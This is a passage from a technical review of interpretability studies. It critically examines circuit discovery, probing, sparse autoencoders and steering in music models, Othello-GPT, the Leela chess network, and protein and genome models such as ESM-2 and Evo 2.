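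Yu and Xia describe their circuits as necessary, and the removal test supports this for most passages. They did not test whether the circuits are sufficient, which would require keeping a circuit's edges and removing the other 94% to 98%, much as *Retrieval and competition* (2026) does with components in a protein model.

### A new circuit for every prediction

Yu and Xia acknowledge that each passage has its own circuit, and they don't identify a set of heads that all passages share. Because they cut an edge in all heads of a layer at once, their test can't single out any head. Wang and colleagues could say what each group of heads does in any sentence of the same form, but there is no equivalent yet for music, such as a group of heads that finds the tonic.

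Differences between the circuits don't necessarily mean that the model handles each tune differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked different, but edges found with rare words also worked for common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. One could look for a similar core in the music models by matching edges by role, such as "from the dominant's root letter to the final position", and testing whether the edges that recur across tunes are enough to perform the task.

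### Zeroing attention without rescaling

Yu and Xia set some attention weights to zero and leave the others unchanged, so the weights no longer add up to one and the head copies less. In the earlier example with three notes, the weights were 0.665 for C, 0.245 for E and 0.090 for G, and the head's output was (7.1, 2.9). Zeroing the weight for C leaves (0.45, 2.9). Rescaling the other two weights to add up to one would give (1.3, 8.7) instead.

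The unscaled output is less than half as long as the original, and outputs like it may never occur in normal use. This unusual state, rather than the loss of information about C, could cause part of the damage. Testing random edges hardly reveals the problem, because zeroing a tiny weight barely changes the total.

Rescaling is also imperfect, because it amplifies whatever remains. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and used averages from similar sentences instead. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions as with zeros. The harmonic circuits might well pass the same check, and running it would replace an argument about which method is right.

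### Chord names or sounding harmony?

The most serious limit is that the input already contains the root letter the model has to predict. The ABC header states the key, and each passage begins with a tonic chord whose name includes that letter. A model could succeed by learning to return to the tonic's letter after the dominant's letter, without relating either chord to the notes of the tune.

Yu and Xia sorted each circuit's edges by whether they involve chord names and removed the same number from each group, about 45 on average. The effect in the table is how much more the margin fell than it did when they removed random edges.

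| Edges | Share of circuit, ChatMusician | Effect | Share of circuit, MuPT | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one chord name | 10.7% | 1.36 | 4.5% | 0.44 |
| Between chord names | 6.7% | 0.56 | 2.8% | 0.11 |
| From a chord name to other text | 8.2% | 0.57 | 5.0% | 0.05 |
| From other text to a chord name | 16.3% | 0.09 | 19.8% | −0.13 |
| Between other tokens | 58.0% | −0.05 | 67.8% | 0.02 |

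Yu and Xia suggest that the models first build a representation of each chord within the chord's name. Most edges in each circuit are between other tokens, including those in the melody, and these edges have almost no effect. But this comparison somewhat favours the small groups. In ChatMusician, 45 edges are more than half of those within chord names but only about a tenth of those between other tokens, so the test could miss a few important melody edges.

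The results for the chorales were similar. Removing all of the circuit's edges that come from notes in the four voices did slightly less harm than removing the same number of random edges. Edges from the bass, which often sounds the chord's root, mattered even less than random ones. Yu and Xia draw no firm conclusion from this result because the sample is small and the input already includes every chord's root.

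So the circuits seem to follow written chord names much more than the notes. A direct test would rename the chords and keep the notes the same. If the prediction followed the new names, the model would be relying on notation. One could also trace circuits in Aria, the piano model from the chorale patching experiment, because its input contains no chord names or key.

### Where a song gets its style

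Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) also studied style in *Music Circuit*. They examined YuE2, which turns lyrics and a style description into a complete song in three stages. It writes a score in ABC notation, produces music tokens from the lyrics and score, and renders the tokens as sound. Each stage can read the style description.

The researchers had YuE2 set 128 short lyrics to music in five styles: pop, metal, funk, blues and country. They kept the 69 lyrics for which two automatic judges, CLAP and Gemini 3.6 Flash, classified the style of all five versions correctly. They used 54 of these for the analysis and the other 15 for testing.

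To find out which stage determines the style, the researchers gave or withheld the style description at each of the three stages separately, which makes eight combinations. They measured the effect as the CLAP score for the intended style minus the highest score for any other style. A description adds less at one stage if another already has it, so they used Shapley values, which average each stage's gain over the settings of the other two, weighted so that the three shares add up to the whole effect. Score planning accounted for 76%, the music tokens for 23% and the final rendering for almost nothing. They excluded pop because YuE2 already tends to write pop without a style description.

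Replacing only the score, with no style description in the later stages, raised the number of recognised songs from 6 to 115 out of 216. This is a surprisingly large share for a stage that doesn't choose any instruments. The later stages presumably infer much of the style from the score.

One reason they can do so is that YuE2 often gives songs in the same style the same key. It wrote 51 of the 69 metal songs in D sharp minor and 59 of the 69 blues songs in G minor. Key, tempo and metre alone identify the style 77.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Few musicians would regard D sharp minor as a defining feature of metal, so the "style" in the score stage is partly a set of conventions particular to YuE2.

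### A direction that changes as the score unfolds

For each style, Yu and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction at several points in the score, comparing each song with the average of the five versions of the same lyrics. They could usually identify the style at every point, but the direction changed from point to point. The direction at the start of the score was nearly perpendicular to all later ones, and only those after 128 and 256 tokens were clearly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.57. The neurons that contributed most at the start barely overlapped with those at later points.

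They conclude that the model represents style dynamically rather than as a fixed vector. But an ABC score starts with a header, where style affects the key and metre, while later tokens are mostly notes. After 128 tokens, two songs can also be at different points in a phrase. YuE2 might store the style once, at the style description tokens, and retrieve only the information relevant to the next token at each later position. Measuring directions at the style description tokens would test this.

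For steering, the researchers still wanted one direction per style. They ran the model on the same score with and without the style description and recorded the difference in activations, Δa, at each position p. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to positions where the description changed the next-token probabilities more:

δ = Σ KL_p Δa_p / Σ KL_p

KL_p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the description strongly affects the choice of key (KL = 3, difference (4, 0)) and weakly affects a later note (KL = 1, difference (0, 4)). The weighted average is (3, 1), while the plain average is (2, 2). In YuE2, the top 5% of positions account for 59% of the total divergence on average.

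The researchers ranked each component by how far its share of δ pushes the residual stream towards the style. For the score stage, they kept 560 components, made up of 392 neurons and 168 attention heads. A separate set of 560 serves the music-token stage. The score-stage circuit is sparse in neurons, with 0.23% of YuE2's total, but it includes more than a third of the model's 448 attention heads (16 in each of 28 layers).

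Zeroing the 392 neurons changed the output about 80% as much as removing the style description did, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This is good evidence that YuE2 uses these neurons for style. The evidence for the heads is weaker, because zeroing the same number of random heads also changed the output substantially.

### Steering with the circuit

In the main test, Yu and colleagues gave YuE2 no style description and added half of δ to the selected components at every step of the score. They also steered the music-token stage. Each method produced 150 songs from 15 lyrics, each in five styles with two sets of random seeds. A song counted as a hit if the judge recognised the intended style, and unfinished songs counted as misses.

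| Method | Hits, CLAP | Hits, Gemini | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style description | 30 | 30 | 53 s |
| Style prompt | 113 | 111 | 66 s |
| Ordinary steering at one layer | 118 | 120 | 177 s |
| Random circuit | 34 | 33 | 58 s |
| Circuit | 133 | 126 | 84 s |

The circuit's lead over the prompt comes mostly from metal and funk, where CLAP recognised 49 of the circuit's 60 songs and 30 of the prompt's. The lead also comes from later in the songs. The circuit and the prompt were practically equal on the first 30 seconds, with 122 and 123 hits, but the circuit led by 126 to 93 on the middle 20 seconds.

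The circuit differs from ordinary steering mainly in stability. It produced 4 truncated songs, compared with 23 for ordinary steering. Among complete songs, CLAP recognised 91% from the circuit and 93% from ordinary steering.

It's less clear that the choice of components explains the improvement. A neuron or head normally writes to the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so adding a constant to its activation adds a constant vector to the stream. Circuit steering is therefore ordinary steering at many layers, with vectors restricted to what the chosen components can write. In a smaller test with 70 songs, the researchers added the KL-weighted direction directly to the residual stream. With CLAP as the judge, this produced 60 hits, compared with 65 for the circuit and 52 for ordinary steering, and only one song was truncated. The CLAP results suggest that the weighting explains more of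 the improvement than the selection of components does. With Gemini as the judge, however, the weighted direction produced only 50 hits, compared with 58 for the circuit and 54 for ordinary steering.

Eleven people also rated how well clips fitted the target style. For the four styles other than pop, the average rating was 1.70 out of 5 without a style description, 3.79 with the prompt and 3.63 with the circuit. The listeners chose the prompt's clip as the closest match 27 times and the circuit's 14 times. This difference could be due to chance, but their responses don't support the claim that the circuit works better than the prompt, which is based on the automatic judges.

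The circuit and the prompt also differ in the keys and metres they produce for a style. With the prompt, 93% of metal scores were in D sharp minor, while with the circuit, half were in C sharp minor. The circuit never produced the 6/8 metre that the prompt often produces for blues. Their effects on instrumentation were much more similar, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 across 13 instruments.

The method needs adjusting for other attributes. For male and female voices, a circuit built from the first music token gave 38 hits out of 64, compared with 41 for a prompt and 32 with neither. Averaging over the first 128 tokens reduced the circuit's hits to 34.

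### Two meanings of "circuit"

The two music studies use the same word for different things, and neither matches the GPT-2 example.

| | Wang and colleagues | Yu and Xia | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Heads and the paths between them | Edges between tokens, with all heads of a layer combined | Neurons and heads, without the paths between them |
| Scope | One type of sentence | One prediction | One style, for any lyrics |
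| Main test | Keep the circuit and replace the other heads | Remove the circuit | Add to the circuit's activations |

*Harmonic Circuit* does not identify which components use the routes it maps, and *Music Circuit* does not show how the components it identifies work together. Neither paper gives a step-by-step account like the one for "Mary" and "John". Such an account would have to identify, for example, which heads find the tonic and which detect the dominant, and show how the two signals combine.

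Both teams also claim to be first. Yu and Xia say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first systematic circuit-discovery study in music. This seems right if a circuit has to include connections between components, but earlier work had intervened on individual components. In 2024, Vélez Vásquez and colleagues replaced the outputs of separate attention and MLP blocks in MusicGen, and Koo and colleagues probed and steered its individual attention heads.

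Yu and colleagues claim that theirs is the first work to analyse and control musical style at the circuit level in a large music generation model. This claim depends more heavily on the word "circuit", because *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) had already traced control of genre, mood, instruments, tempo and vocal gender to a few layers that read the text prompt, such as layers 12 to 14 of 24 in Stable Audio Open. *Music Circuit* is more fine-grained because it selects single neurons and heads, but it wasn't the first to locate the parts of a music generator that control genre and then steer them. Neither of the two circuit studies cites any of this earlier work.

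## Board games, where the true position is known

In a board game, the moves played so far determine what stands on every square, and a short program can compute it. Researchers can check a direction they find inside a model against this true position, whereas in music another analyst might dispute a label such as G major. The rules also determine which moves are legal next, so after an intervention researchers can check the model's predictions exactly, without judging whether the result sounds right.

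### A model that reads only moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can affect squares far from where the new disc is placed.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, so the vocabulary has 60 tokens. The model receives no board, colours or rules, and the tokens don't indicate that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

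The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02%.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the model's best layer, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

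To test whether the model uses this representation, they picked one disc and adjusted the model's internal states until the probe classified that square differently. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allows eight moves, the score counts the illegal moves among the model's top eight predictions plus the legal moves missing from them.

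With the intervention, the average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without it. Every wrong move counts twice, once as illegal and once as a missing legal move, so the predictions must have been perfect in at least 94% of cases. On boards that legal play can't produce, the average was 0.06. This is the stronger result because the model can't have memorised what follows a position that never occurs.

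### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1:

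| Turn | Owner of the disc | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | Black |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | White |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | White |

A linear probe can only add weighted numbers. The two black rows add up to (0, 0), and so do the two white rows, so no choice of weights can give both black rows a higher score than both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can do this, which explains why the earlier nonlinear probes succeeded. A linear probe on a list of sounding notes has the same problem with chord quality.

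In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would be correct on about 76% of squares. The linear probe's 75% accuracy with black and white labels therefore suggests that it recovered almost no information about colour, although the model encoded that information in a form very close to the one the probe was designed to detect.

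*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently reached the same result and explains why the relative labels are natural. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, whatever their colours. Some of Othello-GPT's attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

The better labels also made intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding one vector at each layer, which produced an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc produced an average of 0.02 errors.

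So a failed linear probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels. In music, a chord can be labelled by name, such as "C major", or relative to the tonic with a Roman numeral, such as "I". If a model stores chords in the relative form, a linear probe for chord names might fail for the same reason as the probe for black and white. Testing both sets of labels would take little work.

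The finding that models recover the board holds across several network designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the features were very similar across models.

### Many local rules

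Othello-GPT can't reconstruct a position as a person would, by replaying the game and updating the board after each move, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

Nanda and colleagues found some of the steps the Othello model uses to track the board. Attention heads in the first layer collect the squares that have already been played, after which a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. A direction in the model's activations also marks the discs that the latest move flipped. When the researchers subtracted this direction for one flipped disc, the predicted moves changed to match a board where that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

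Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about move 30 onwards, all the legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. Editing the board representation still controlled the predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. They therefore suggest that several circuits contribute to the same prediction.

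Later work describes these contributions as many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) builds on a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues, who found a neuron with this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a good guess because a disc at A4 often captures along that row. If the move captured only along a diagonal, the discs in the row keep their colours and other neurons have to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect patterns that make a particular move legal, and confirmed the neurons' role by intervening on them.

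The 2025 study fits a decision tree to each MLP neuron, using the true board as input. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so a good fit suggests that the neuron follows an explicit rule. The neurons for trapping discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. This supports the idea that the model relies on many local rules, although it doesn't rule out a more compact procedure elsewhere in the network.

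Local rules can also fail in unusual positions. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Othello-GPT played 1,000 games with each move sampled from its predicted probabilities, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move. About one move in 500 was illegal, roughly twenty times the error rate for top predictions.

Training data also matters. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of work by Vafa and colleagues, a version trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. Most of its games also become invalid when a few of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. In Li and colleagues' earlier championship version, 5.17% of top predictions were illegal, and nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 9.4% of squares. A probe can therefore recover most of the board even from a model that treats the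 same position differently depending on the moves that led to it.

### Scoring autoencoders against the board

There is usually no known correct interpretation of a sparse autoencoder's features, so studies of MusicGen relied on other models and listeners to interpret them. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) could check features against the known board position. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a similar model that had learned chess from 16 million game transcripts. They scored each autoencoder in two ways.

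The first is coverage. For every fact about a square, such as "there is a knight on f3", they find the single feature that predicts it best and record its F1 score:

coverage = average over all facts of (highest F1 of any one feature)

The second is board reconstruction. They use 1,000 games to find the features that are at least 95% precise for some fact about the board. In 1,000 other games, they mark a fact as true whenever one of its features is active, then compare the resulting board with the real one.

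The two scores can differ widely. Suppose ten features each detect a knight on f3 in a different tenth of the positions that have one, with no false positives. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 is only 0.18, even though the ten features together identify the knight every time.

| Score | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained model | Autoencoder, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
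| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The autoencoders' reconstruction scores are close to those of the probes, but coverage is much lower. The autoencoders evidently capture most of the board, but often without a separate feature for each fact about it. Untrained models score much lower, which shows that this structure comes from training.

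The Othello coverage scores need a correction, however. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring program divides by 192 facts but ignores the 64 about empty squares, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. If this affected the published 0.52, the average over the 128 counted facts is 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 is above 0.667, so it must come from a different calculation, and the table exaggerates the autoencoders' shortfall.

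Researchers hoped that these scores would identify the best type of autoencoder, but the results since then are mixed. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design that nests smaller sets of features inside larger ones, and found no clear difference from four other designs when at most 150 features were active. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs, each with roughly 220 active features, and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. The first study found that scores tend to peak at 150 active features or fewer, so some of this range may reflect how well each design tolerates a higher number.

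A good score also covers only the facts researchers chose to test. Cao and colleagues instead tested whether internal states reveal an illegal move inserted into a game. Their detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the state changes from one turn to the next, because these changes tend to become unusually small after an illegal move. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or 75% when it used the best autoencoder's features. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 94%, so the labels helped far more than the autoencoder did.

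### Looking ahead in chess

Othello-GPT has to work out the current position, but the chess engine Leela Chess Zero receives it as input, so researchers can ask whether Leela's network considers future positions. The engine normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 heads each, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

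Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning line and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook makes the third move.

Activation patching required a second position that differed slightly from the original but had a different best move. The researchers generated many small changes, such as adding or removing a piece, and chose ones that strongly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. This makes it less likely that the patches only disturb simple rules that both networks share. They then copied Leela's activations for one square at one layer from the altered position into the original.

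In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

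One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing the single attention weight for this connection had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together, and it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. A probe on the weaker network, which has learned chess but can't solve these puzzles, would be a stricter comparison.

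Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they don't describe the algorithm it uses. Their puzzle filter also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects are weaker when it lands elsewhere.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) groups puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, especially if the third move gives checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low.

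In 609 positions with two roughly equal lines, disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But Cruz can't tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The results depend strongly on the type of puzzle, which seems to favour specialised mechanisms over a general search and resembles Othello-GPT's reliance on local rules.

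### Solutions that the last layers overrule

Even a real look-ahead mechanism doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela and found many puzzles where the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. After filtering like that of Jenner and colleagues, 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles remained, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

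The model still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP must have displaced it. Likewise, finding a circuit for the tonic in a music model would not show how often the output follows it.

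Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a preference for safe play. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed without steering and failed 129 that it had solved.

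This shows that the preference affects the output, but besides recovering solutions that the network had already found, the steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Since so many solutions are sacrifices, any push towards riskier moves should help. Puzzles with quiet winning moves would be a better test, because a general push towards riskier moves would make the results worse.

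## Protein and genome models, where annotations are incomplete

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a genome is a much longer chain of DNA bases. Biologists write both as strings of letters, using 20 letters for the common amino acids and four for the bases, so a language model can read them one letter at a time. Protein models such as ESM-2 learn by filling in hidden amino acids, as MusicBERT fills in hidden parts of scores. The genome model Evo 2 learns by predicting the next base. Neither model receives information about what a stretch of sequence does.

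Researchers interpret features in protein and genome models by comparing them with databases of known structures and functions, but these databases have large gaps. In Othello, a feature that indicates a disc on an empty square is wrong, because the board state is fully known. When a protein feature activates where the database has no entry, the feature may be wrong or the database may be incomplete.

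### Attention between amino acids that touch

Two amino acids can be far apart in the chain but close together once the protein folds. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, tested whether attention heads connect such pairs. They counted two amino acids as being in contact if they were within 8 ångströms (0.8 millionths of a millimetre) of each other in the folded protein and at least six positions apart in the chain. For each head in five protein models, they took all attention weights above 0.3 in a sample of 5,000 proteins and computed

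share = pairs in contact with a weight above 0.3 / all pairs with a weight above 0.3

Only 1.3% of all amino acid pairs are in contact, but these pairs received 63.2% of the strong attention from the best head in one model and between 44.5% and 58.5% from the best heads in the other four. A likely reason is that amino acids in contact affect each other, so one helps the model predict the other. Binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, make up 4.8% of positions, yet they received more than half of the strong attention from 22 heads in one model.

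Vig and colleagues compared the results with these background rates and with a copy of each model whose attention weights were shuffled. Neither check accounts for distance along the chain. Contacts are more common between amino acids that are moderately far apart, so a head that mostly attends across such distances would exceed 1.3%, though it would be unlikely to reach 63%. The binding-site result is easier to doubt, because some heads attend mainly to one amino acid and binding sites contain more of some amino acids than others. One head sent 49% of its strong attention to binding sites and 64% to sites that cells modify chemically after making the protein. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some positions must have both labels, and the head may be responding to something else they share.

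Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as purely associative, so it does not show whether the predictions depend on these heads. The same question is disputed for attention in language models.

### Matching features to a protein database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2. The model's state at each amino acid has 320 numbers, and each autoencoder has 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database that marks binding sites, structural patterns and functional regions called domains.

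Ordinary F1 scores work badly here because a domain can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may respond to only one or two of them. One feature activates on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.011 because it misses nearly all of the amino acids in each domain, so its F1 is only 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid but recall per domain:

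recall = domains where the feature activates at least once / all domains

With this change, the recombinase feature has a recall and F1 of 1. The score now measures whether a feature reliably marks a domain rather than whether it covers the whole domain.

They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The table gives the highest numbers for any layer.

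| | Number per layer | Matching a concept | Share | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 24.9% | 143 |
| Single neurons | 320 | 46 | 14.4% | 15 |
| Autoencoder features, model with shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Simon and Zou regard the gap between 2,548 features and 46 neurons that match a concept as strong evidence for superposition. But there are 32 times as many features as neurons, so the share that match is less than twice as high. The rise from 15 concepts matched by neurons to 143 matched by features is more persuasive, although the larger set of features also has more chances to match each concept.

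The comparison may also underrate neurons. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, then counted it as active above a threshold. A neuron that signals a concept with a strongly negative value would therefore seem inactive. Their "neurons" are the 320 numbers of the residual stream, so the result doesn't test Cammarata's argument about MLP neurons.

The comparison with shuffled weights gives a much clearer result. Hundreds of features in the shuffled model still responded to specific amino acids, which are already present in the input, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The original model's matches therefore depend on what it learned in training.

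### Steering a protein model

Collagen, a structural protein, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou found three features that activate on this repeating pattern. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later, and increased the activation of the three features at the glycine only. The predicted probability of glycine also rose at the hidden position. Three other features that respond to glycine anywhere affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

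This is a good control because both sets of features detect glycine, but only those for the repeating pattern influenced the later position. The pattern is also very simple. Simon and Zou chose it because a change in the probability of one amino acid is easy to measure, while most biological concepts have no such test.

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan et al. (2025) steered ESMFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the internal states of a much larger model, ESM-2. They kept the amino acid sequence fixed and made the predicted protein expose more of its surface to water. The experiment shows that the autoencoder's features influence the prediction, but it doesn't provide a way to make such a protein, because a real protein's sequence largely determines how it folds.

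### Discovery, database gap or noise

Fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found match a Swiss-Prot concept. A feature without a match could represent biology that nobody has described, something well known that the database hasn't recorded, or a concept outside the 433 they tested. It could also be noise, such as an accident of the autoencoder's training or a pattern in the data with no biological role.

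Gaps in the database also lower the scores of good features. Suppose a feature activates on 100 real examples of a motif (a short, recurring sequence pattern) and nowhere else. If the database lists 60 of them, the feature's precision is 0.6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.75. If the database lists only 30, the F1 is 0.46, and the feature falls below the threshold of 0.5 even though every activation is correct. The scoring is therefore most likely to reject features for the concepts that biologists have annotated least.

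Simon and Zou followed up some of these apparent errors. One feature activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a known motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. They used another feature in the same way to find missing labels for peptidase S1, a type of protein-cutting domain. InterPro's entries confirm that the labels were missing from Swiss-Prot, but both motifs were known and already recorded there. Simon and Zou don't report what share of the apparent errors were missing labels, so these examples don't show how likely another apparent error is to be one.

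A third feature activates next to the binding sites of certain enzymes that attach sugars. Most of the proteins that activate it have no binding sites marked in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou used the one protein with marked sites to propose locations in the others. They say these proposals still need validation.

Automatic labelling can describe features that match no Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. This test is stricter than the listeners' check of MusicGen's feature labels, because a description has to work on new examples. But Claude also received the database's information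 about the new proteins, so a feature tied to an unrecorded function would still be hard to describe.

### Protein families and shortcuts

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a larger version of ESM-2, with 650 million parameters. They called a feature family-specific if it identified the members of one InterPro protein family with an F1 above 0.7, and a large subset of the features met this threshold. One responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of bacterial enzymes, but only weakly to similar helices in other proteins. This suggests that the model works partly by identifying a protein's family and using stored information about its members.

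To test this, Adams and colleagues increased a family-specific feature and had the model rewrite the sequence. The sequence changed least at the positions that evolution has conserved across the family, which they take as a sign that the feature encodes information about the family. But the model's predictions are probably most confident at conserved positions anyway, so almost any moderate disturbance might change those positions least. Increasing unrelated features by the same amount would show whether the pattern depends on the feature being family-specific.

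Their other method connects features to a biological property without a label for each feature. They trained linear probes on the features to predict properties such as where in the cell a protein ends up, then examined the features with the largest weights. These probes predicted about as well as probes trained on ESM-2's original states, and better for local structure, such as whether an amino acid is part of a helix.

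For proteins found in the cell nucleus, the top features respond to nuclear localisation signals, the short sequences that direct a protein there. Adams and colleagues point out that if biologists hadn't already known about these signals, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis to test. The same method exposes shortcuts. In an early layer, the top feature for helices just detects proline, an amino acid that often appears where a helix ends. Predictions of how well a protein withstands heat rely mostly on how much of certain amino acids it contains.

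One feature that is important for predicting proteins in the cell membrane remains unexplained. It activates mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine, which have no clear function there. Adams and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a bias in the training data, a flaw in ESM-2 or the autoencoder, or an unknown biological mechanism. The feature's predictive value doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the proline feature is predictive too.

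### A virus feature in Evo 2

Goodfire and the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's 7-billion-parameter version. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) explains that they chose layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection. This layer doesn't use attention, since Evo 2 combines transformer layers with StripedHyena layers.

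The autoencoder has 32,768 features. To match them to biology, the team looked for features that were more active inside annotated regions than outside. They found features for genes, the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of human genes, and helices in the proteins that the DNA encodes. They scored many of these matches with Simon and Zou's version of F1.

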